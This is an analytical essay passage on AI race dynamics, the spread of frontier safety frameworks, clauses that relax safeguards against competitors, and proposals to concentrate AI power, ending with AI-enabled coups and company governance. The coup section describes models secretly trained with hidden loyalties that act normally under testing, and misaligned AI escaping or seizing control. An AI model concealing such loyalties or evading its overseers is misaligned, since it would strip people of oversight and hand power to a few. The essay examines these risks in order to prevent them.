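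In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The table shows what happens as the most powerful version becomes safer. The overall chances follow from the model's rules, assuming that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour open to them.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
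|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy their most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version | 17% |
| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version | 6% |

Researchers who cut the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% would therefore more than quadruple the overall chance of disaster. Even if they cut it to 6%, the world would be slightly worse off than if they had done nothing.

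Safer technology makes the race riskier under fairly specific conditions. The states must be holding back their most powerful version because they fear a disaster, and the safety improvement must be large enough to overcome that fear but too small to make deployment safe. The weaker version must also be fairly safe and moderately effective, so that cautious states have something else to use. The problem is more likely when enmity is low, because friendlier rivals have less reason to take risks. Bitter enemies may already be deploying their most powerful version, in which case making it safer reduces the danger.

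Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making the weaker version safer. This advice is awkward for a careful developer that hopes to lower its rivals' risk by publishing its methods. But AI companies already release powerful models in quick succession, so extra safety probably helps for most of their products. In Gan's model of three racing companies, more safety research made them race faster but still lowered the total risk. Compensation is more worrying for steps that companies still hesitate to take, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human review, because a partly effective safety technique might persuade them to go ahead.

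### The climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures can do harm merely by postponing failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Giving her the chalk is wrong, because she would break a few bones if she fell now and might die if she fell later.

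The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

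If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to decide which premise is false.

Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, and that destruction doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does. Even if AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, random fluctuations would eventually put harm ahead, and the damage would be greater the later this happened.

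The argument depends heavily on the late failure being certain. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a late one 100. If safety measures turn a certain early failure into a certain late one, they add 90 units of harm. But if they prevent the early failure and leave a 5% chance of the late one, the expected harm falls from 10 units to 5. Safety measures are worthwhile here as long as the chance of a late failure stays below 10%. If the late failure would do 1,000 units of harm, the chance has to stay below 1%, so the argument is strongest if the possible harm grows without limit. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it stops working once the harm reaches a maximum. If extinction is that maximum, then once AI can kill everyone, delaying a failure no longer makes it worse and gives people more years to live.

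Failure is certain only if AI keeps becoming more powerful. People could use the time gained from safety measures to agree on a limit to its power.

Others accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues think that the same human weaknesses would undermine these efforts, and that measures to limit damage may also postpone failure. But they concede that some measures do well at both postponing failure and limiting damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and also let her catch herself when she slipped, so a fall from higher up might hurt her less. Many AI safety measures could be more like handles than chalk, for instance a reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system.

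The argument's biggest weakness is that it compares only first failures. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack much larger but still saves 2,000 lives. They agree that saving the village is right, but reply that later AI disasters aren't certain and that an early one might help prevent them. The case against safety measures therefore depends on whether an early failure would stop companies from building more capable AI. An injured climber has to stop, but an industry can apologise, fix the fault and continue. The leading AI companies went on competing after the intrusions of 2026.

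In a related paper, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein propose using AI accidents to win support for a ban on research into dangerous systems. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people be seriously harmed for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also point out that companies can describe a small accident as a technical fault, while a very large one may come too late. A deceptive system might cause no accidents until it was powerful enough to take control. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also struggle to use it to argue for safety.

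## Whether a careful leader raises the industry's standards

A careful developer that speeds up the race can still lower total risk if its example makes rivals safer. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on this effect, the influence term i in the break-even condition. In his account, a company wins recruits, customers or good press by adopting a responsible practice, and its rivals then adopt it to stop losing out. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

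Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some practice it was known for, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has seen this firsthand, but he doesn't name the practices or the rivals, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

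A rival has a commercial reason to copy a practice only if copying it costs less than losing people and business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 20 engineers a year to a competitor that publishes risk assessments, and that each engineer is worth $5 million to it. The company should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on its own assessments, far more than they would cost. But if the competitor attracts those engineers by holding back a leading model for four months, matching that delay might cost billions. Outsiders also have to be able to see the practice, or at least its paperwork. So if Amodei is right about the mechanism, cheap and visible practices should spread furthest.

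Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners who defend computer systems against attack. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial losses for safety, but it counts as influence on the industry only if rivals do the same.

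### The spread of safety frameworks

The best test so far is the spread of frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer describes which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will use if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models. It said at the time that it hoped other developers would adopt the standard and create a "race to the top".

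Other frameworks followed, and then a law:

| Standard | What it has in common with Anthropic's policy | How binding it is | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards | Voluntary, and OpenAI can revise it | A proposal by outside evaluators, government interest, public alarm |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Thresholds called Critical Capability Levels | Voluntary, and Google can revise it | The Seoul AI summit, held the same month |
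| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A promise by 16 companies, later 20, to publish a framework | Voluntary; at least eight had not published one by December 2025 | Governments organised the summit |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A duty on large developers to publish a framework and follow it | Law, but developers choose their own thresholds | A California senator was already discussing responsible scaling in 2023 |

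In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google took eight, which is longer than "a few" suggests. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline. A government deadline explains this timing better than a gradual loss of recruits does. Still, such frameworks already existed when the governments in Seoul asked for them, and companies may have agreed more readily because Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that a company could operate under one.

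The idea also didn't start at Anthropic. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed it with much of the thinking coming from Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out a week after Anthropic's policy and set out what any such policy should contain:

- limits on the capabilities a developer can handle safely;
- the protections it needs up to those limits;
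- tests that give early warning;
- a plan to pause if protections fall behind;
- ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word.

METR had been consulting several parties and thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. By then a British minister and a California state senator were also talking about responsible scaling. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for the idea. Public alarm was also high, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had begun to warn of catastrophe that year.

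Other developers might well have adopted frameworks without Anthropic's example, but Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many of the 11 companies that followed modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. CA23 (2026), a critic who calls Anthropic's overall strategy deeply flawed, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Judging by the timing, I think Anthropic deserves credit for the frameworks' format and for their arriving some months sooner, but much less for their existing at all.

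### What the other companies copied

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December of that year. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development, which could put a company behind its competitors, and seven commit to testing in a way that draws out a model's full abilities.

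This roughly fits the cost argument, though eleven of the twelve also cover protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and good security is expensive. But a mention in a framework shows little, because two companies can both promise security while one plans to stop ordinary criminals and the other a foreign intelligence service.

To comply with its own policy, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Classifiers add cost and sometimes block harmless questions, so their adoption is better evidence of influence than another published document. But according to Constantin, Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this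 to sell against the company. The market that Amodei relies on to spread good practices can therefore also discourage them.

### From company policy to law

A company can ignore a voluntary framework without breaking the law. SB 53 fixes this by requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary standards, including its own, helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI rather than at a developer, also call company frameworks a foundation for these rules.

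There is good reason to believe them, because legislators can more easily require something that companies already do. Nobody can then say that it's impossible or ruinous. METR hoped for this in 2023, expecting voluntary policies to give regulators tested practices to start from and experienced people to hire.

But legislators required roughly what companies had already accepted. SB 53 makes developers describe how they set and assess their thresholds, and lets them choose what those thresholds are. It doesn't require anyone to pause. Legally requiring a company to follow its own framework may even tempt it to promise less. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so its legally enforceable promises can differ from those in its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR had warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and had expected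 outsiders to want higher standards than developers set for themselves.

A leading company can also use its influence over legislators to ask for weaker rules. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law (statement reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Mowshowitz thought this missed the point, because a company that circulates a draft bill is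 asking for what the draft says. If a company helps to pass a state law and then helps to replace it with a weaker federal one, its influence on the final standard is negative, whatever it intended.

### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Companies also adopted provisions that can spread lower standards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks measure their own models' risk partly against competitors' models. The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a company might weaken its safeguards if a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

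METR's original proposal allowed something similar. A developer could keep scaling if other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities plainly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy was narrower, allowing looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with the government.

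In October 2024 Anthropic widened this to cover any developer that had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the overall danger and pressing the US government to act. Between February and April 2025, the other five companies published provisions of their own:

- Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but still says it may adjust security if comparable public models have less.
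- Meta treats a model as critically dangerous only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model.
- Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with tools that are already available, which could include competitors' models.
- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival lacks comparable ones. It must announce the change, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's.

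Nobody has shown that the other companies took the idea for these clauses from Anthropic, and companies under the same pressure might write similar ones independently. But the timing suggests Anthropic's influence about as strongly here as it does for the frameworks, so anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of frameworks because it published first should also give it some of the blame for these clauses.

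The reasoning behind the clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company that refuses to help may inconvenience its customers without making anyone safer. This applies the replacement argument to a safeguard instead of a company, and it too holds only if the harm would happen anyway.

Williams and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. The terrorist may not know which model is the least protected, or may find it hard to use. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. Accidents are a clearer case, because more people receive harmful medical advice if a second popular chatbot starts giving it. And if each badly protected model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two such models and nearly 6% with six.

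A company would also need to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and competitors keep much of that secret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wasn't certain whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could respond to the same uncertainty about a competitor's model by assuming whatever would justify doing so.

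Small increases in risk add up even if every company judges them correctly. Suppose six companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each accepts a 10% rise in total risk because it seems small. Total risk then rises by 77%. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold every owner liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

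OpenAI's requirement to stay above the rival prevents the worst version of this, in which companies undercut one another in turn. But it still lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else can fall. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause, Williams and Freund worried that companies with similar policies would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs. But in the same revision, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is similar. If every developer promised this, an affordable improvement at one company could spread without anyone having to lose recruits first.

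### Whether influence requires leading, or building at all

Amodei concedes that a leader has more influence but "also accelerates the field". In October 2026 he said that the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. A month later he added in a footnote that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. These statements are compatible, since several companies are at the frontier, but the second implies that a careful developer could stay slightly behind and keep some of its influence while adding less to the race.

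Anthropic's history supports the footnote. Anthropic was a close follower when it published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the clearest success of the Race to the Top, in September 2023. The most capable model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4.

The break-even condition shows what a company might gain by staying behind. Suppose, as before, that a rival has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer has a 15% risk. The other numbers here are invented. As the leader, the careful developer has a 50% chance of getting there first, cuts rivals' risk by 4 percentage points and adds 8 points to the total risk by speeding up the race, which brings the total to 28.5%. As a follower, it has a 20% chance of getting there first, cuts rivals' risk by 3 points and adds 3 points to the total, which comes to 27.6%, so following is slightly better. Other numbers would favour leading, especially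 if a follower had little influence on rivals or sped up the race almost as much as a leader. But influence on rivals reduces the risk only if a rival gets there first, so a founder who justifies the risk by the company's high chance of winning can't also count the full benefit of its example to rivals.

A company can't deliberately stay behind for long if it needs investors and customers who want the best model. That may be the most practical argument for leading, though it is a financial one. CA23 notes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, which gives a developer motivated by safety another reason to want it.

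Much of what spread came from people who don't build frontier models. METR devised the framework. Biologists outside the companies had warned that language models could remove barriers to making biological weapons, and METR used their work in its first example of a dangerous capability. By December 2025, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered biological or chemical threats. Anthropic measures its security against levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Governments got 16 companies to make the same promise in one month, and California turned a promise into a legal duty. Legislators can also bind a developer that doesn't care about its reputation among safety-minded recruits, which no company's example can do.

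None of these outsiders could show that a safeguard works in a large business. METR could propose that developers tie safeguards to capabilities, but a developer had to try it, find out what it cost and report back. Anthropic did so and learned that its stricter bioweapon safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost. It also learned, as an outside evaluator would have, that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. As a result, Anthropic had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

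Gaining that knowledge requires at least one willing developer, but not necessarily one founded for the purpose. An established developer could have tried METR's proposal first, under pressure from its staff or a government. Developers can also raise standards by cooperating instead of competing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, reports of near misses and agreements to pause at shared thresholds as possibilities. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and six large companies share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter them from doing more. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows, and Felstead proposes that Congress or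 the regulators explicitly protect such cooperation.

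## Concentrating power in hands thought to be safe

A good example can't restrain a developer that doesn't care about its reputation, so some people who worry about AI have wanted a careful actor to get so far ahead that nobody else's carelessness matters. At the extreme, that actor would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

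Few people would openly ask for power to be concentrated in hands thought to be safe. But in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025) describes a widespread assumption in AI safety circles that fewer leading projects would be safer, and perhaps that one would be ideal. Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, rejects the assumption.

### The case for fewer hands

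There are good arguments for the assumption. In most of the race models discussed earlier, having fewer competitors reduces the pressure to cut corners. A developer two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a fault and still be ahead. Security is also easier with fewer projects, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of a dangerous model. Toner adds that a few projects could coordinate more easily if they neared AGI without having solved alignment, and that governments would have fewer organisations to watch. A dominant actor could also stop other people's reckless projects.

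Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 18%. With a single developer, the chance would be 4%, or 14 percentage points lower. But that developer might use its position to rule everyone else. If permanent tyranny is as bad as a catastrophe, concentration stops being worthwhile once the chance of tyranny reaches about 15%.

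A founder may feel sure that their own chance of abusing power is well under 15%, but power changes hands as people retire, lose elections or sell. If each successive holder has only a 3% chance of abusing it, the chance that somebody does passes 15% with the sixth holder. The first holder's good character therefore offers less protection than it seems to, unless later holders can be removed. Toner notes that most "theories of victory" she has heard involve a single project building AGI, and that their supporters usually put off the question of what happens after it wins.

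### A company in the lead

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. This could concentrate power peacefully by combining two careful companies into one project with a longer lead over everyone else.

The plan requires rivals to agree on which of them is careful, but OpenAI's founders had trouble trusting even one another, as their 2017 dispute over Musk's terms showed.

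A leading company also has no lawful way to force a reckless competitor to stop. It can try to take the competitor's customers, or buy it if the owners will sell and the antitrust authorities allow it. Neither works against a developer backed by a government. So a company that wants to halt other projects has to persuade a state to do it or break the law. This makes a company's lead the weakest form of concentration unless it develops into another form.

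### A state or alliance in the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued for a leading state in his essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024). He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that automated AI research could then produce superintelligence within a year or so. He argued that a lead of even a year or two might be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. *Against racing to AGI* quotes him as saying that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

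Aschenbrenner was worried about safety as well as China. He argued that a two-year lead would leave room to solve alignment problems during the most dangerous period, while a two-month lead would force everyone to rush. The lead would vanish if China stole the models or the research behind them, so he wanted far stricter security at AI companies. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, in something like a Manhattan Project, and preferred this to leaving superintelligence with a start-up's chief executive. He pointed out that American checks and balances had lasted for more than two centuries. He thought that once the democracies were ahead, they could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for not building their own superintelligence.

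Amodei proposed a similar plan in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) and called it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, restrict its adversaries' supply and scale up its AI quickly. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. More countries would join, until even the coalition's opponents would gain more by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", meaning that democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

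These proposals have a better claim to legitimacy than a company's lead, since voters can remove governments. But a country might gain by winning even if the world doesn't, and *Against racing to AGI* points out that racing is morally right only if this particular winner would be much better for everyone. It also questions whether the winner could dominate the losers. If it couldn't, the race would be just as dangerous but wouldn't bring the benefit meant to justify it.

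Rivals can also respond to an attempt to concentrate power. This is the main objection in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state that expects a rival to gain lasting control over it will try to prevent this. It can spy on the rival's AI project, hack it to corrupt training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, which are large and hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought it already described the position of the leading states.

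Suppose Chinese leaders believed that an American project had a 30% chance of ending in lasting domination, and that sabotage would cut this to 10% but carry a 5% risk of war. Even if they thought war was three times as bad as domination, sabotage would look better. American leaders would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, models AI competition between the United States and China. In the model, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The prospect of AI "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first make this worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and misalignment.

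Sabotage might keep the peace if both sides could see each other's projects and knew what would provoke an attack, but those conditions are hard to meet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, so each side may misjudge who is ahead and both may expect to win a war. One fear is that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might fire first in a crisis merely because it believed superintelligence could. They also think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American bid for dominance, justified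 as a response to Chinese competition, could create that competition.

A modest lead for democracies could still be worth having if they used it to negotiate limits that also applied to them. A lead meant to be permanent gives rivals much more reason to attack before it becomes permanent.

### A pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, asked what the first careful team should do once it had a powerful AI it could control. He assumed that less careful teams would follow within months or a few years, and that any one of them could kill everyone. The careful team would therefore need to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single large intervention that would prevent anyone else from building an unaligned superintelligence. His stock example, in "AGI Ruin" (2022), was an AI that builds tiny machines to destroy all the world's graphics processors. He used the example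 to show roughly how much power the task would require, not to recommend that particular act.

Under the proposal, the AI would only need to do one job and stop without causing a disaster on the way. It wouldn't need to share human values in general. But Yudkowsky thought that no weak system could do such a job. Any AI strong enough to do it would already be dangerous, so the team would have to solve a hard alignment problem on the first serious attempt.

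Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, replied in 2022 that the intention could do harm long before anyone carried it out. Planning to disable other people's computers is close to planning an attack on them. Outsiders who learn of the plan have reason to regulate the company, infiltrate it or try to build powerful AI first, and they will trust it less when it proposes cooperation. The plan also damages trust inside the company, because staff must wonder who will give the order, whether their colleagues agree, and what the leaders would do to someone who objected.

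Critch also separated the desired outcome, a world in which nobody can build a runaway AI, from the act meant to bring it about. Many parties could achieve that outcome openly, for example by demonstrating the danger, developing ways to monitor chips and signing treaties, and an advanced AI could help with all of this. Yudkowsky's side could answer that governments may take years to do what has to happen in months, which is a serious answer if the deadline is certain. But a team that wrongly believed time had run out would feel the same urgency, and outsiders would have no chance to correct it.

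In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt large training runs, which states would uphold by force if necessary. Such enforcement also concentrates power. The difference is that the targets know the rule in advance and can avoid attack by obeying it.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. Under the plan, no country could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

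The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, destroying the bombs first and introducing controls later. Each side would have had to trust the other when it was most exposed. The Americans wouldn't disarm before inspections, and the Soviets wouldn't open their country or stop their own programme while only the Americans had the bomb. The talks had stalled by the end of the year.

In the years after 1945, while only the United States had atomic bombs, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of them and threaten war if it refused. He expected the Soviets to give way, but thought that if they didn't, a war in which one side had atomic bombs would be less terrible than a later one in which both did. In a 1959 BBC interview he confirmed that he had held this view, and said that nobody can make such a threat without being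 prepared to have the bluff called. His argument has the same structure as the case for a pivotal act. In both, the chance to act is brief, the expected result of waiting is terrible, and a single use of superior force is supposed to make further force unnecessary.

American leaders never issued Russell's ultimatum, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That July, US intelligence had judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki, using designs from spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The American monopoly also hadn't stopped the Soviets from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

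The United States lost its nuclear monopoly sooner than it expected, its very strict security failed, and the monopoly didn't secure an agreement. The monopoly also didn't lead to American rule over the world. Weakness explains part of this, since the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, though someone who trusts a democratic leader can also credit restraint. The nuclear war that Russell feared hasn't happened, but several close calls suggest that luck was part of the reason.

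The analogy is imperfect, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion. AI helps to design better AI, whereas atomic bombs don't help to design better bombs. A bomb can only threaten destruction, and the consequences of using it helped to restrain its owners. A superintelligence might disable a rival's project without killing anyone, which would make using it more tempting. AI is also easier to copy, because a thief who gets a model's weights has the finished product and doesn't need to build reactors. Finally, the owners of an AI have to consider whether it will obey them, which wasn't a concern with the bomb in 1945.

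### From controlling AI to controlling a country

An actor that becomes dominant abroad may also come to dominate its own country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government, military officers or AI company executives might lead such a group.

Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. The August 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and are instructed to obey one leader, that leader no longer needs the cooperation of the people they replaced.

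A senior employee could also secretly train a model to serve their interests while behaving normally in tests. If the model then helps to build its successors, it can pass on this hidden loyalty. Officials might later install a successor throughout the government and the armed forces without knowing whom it serves. Automating AI research increases the danger because fewer people would be in a position to notice the tampering, and the tools they used to look for it might share the loyalty.

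The third danger is exclusive access. A few people could use a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy to plan against their opponents. Developers who withhold a model for safety create this danger too. While Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models, only the company and its chosen partners could use them. The longer a developer withholds dangerous models, the greater the advantage its staff and allies have over outsiders.

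Alignment doesn't remove these dangers if it means that the model obeys whoever controls it. An AI that reliably carries out its owner's wishes would also carry out an order a soldier might refuse. Amodei acknowledged in his January 2026 essay that AI companies are among those who might misuse such power.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers:

- write rules that forbid their models to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and apply them to internal use too;
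- audit models for hidden loyalties and secure the training process against their own executives;
- publish information about what their models can do and how they use them;
- share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that nobody has exclusive access.

They want governments to buy AI from more than one supplier, to require military systems to obey the law instead of a particular person, and to give legislatures and courts their own AI for oversight. These measures would work best if they were in place before they were needed, since a leader who already commands loyal AI can ignore an auditor.

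Concentrating power to reduce the risk of an AI takeover could instead raise that risk, so supporters may not be able to defend it simply by replying that human tyranny is at least better than an AI takeover. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people attempting a coup would have to give their AI systems great power while having few humans to keep those systems in check. A misaligned AI could then take over from the plotters.

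Power is still fairly widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. A group trying to seize power would still face resistance from many independent institutions, unless those institutions all came to depend on the same few AI suppliers.

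### Who holds control in 2026

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with an unusual division of power. According to *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for investors, an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote, and public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their stock. Each has pledged to give away 80%. The special share lapses only when the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The share protects the founders equally from investors who want faster profits and from those who might one day want more caution.

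The trust is the main check on the founders. It fills four of the seven board seats, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that under the filing, trustees can choose directors and offer advice but have no authority over strategy or daily management. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Requiring the employees' support is safer than letting the founders overrule the trust alone, though employees own stock and many joined because they admired the founders.

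Vacancies and secrecy weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement just before the public offering, when one of the trust's board seats was empty. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees pick their own successors, under an agreement that wasn't public. Lichtenberg lists four trustees in October: a health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They have experience running serious institutions, but Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Trustees who can't judge whether a model is dangerous have to rely on the people they are supposed to supervise.

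At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Bracy (2026) writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep that control even if it sold its stake. Under an agreement with the state, recorded in the California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that considers the company's restructuring a major loss for the public, counts this power as a critical responsibility that the non-profit kept.

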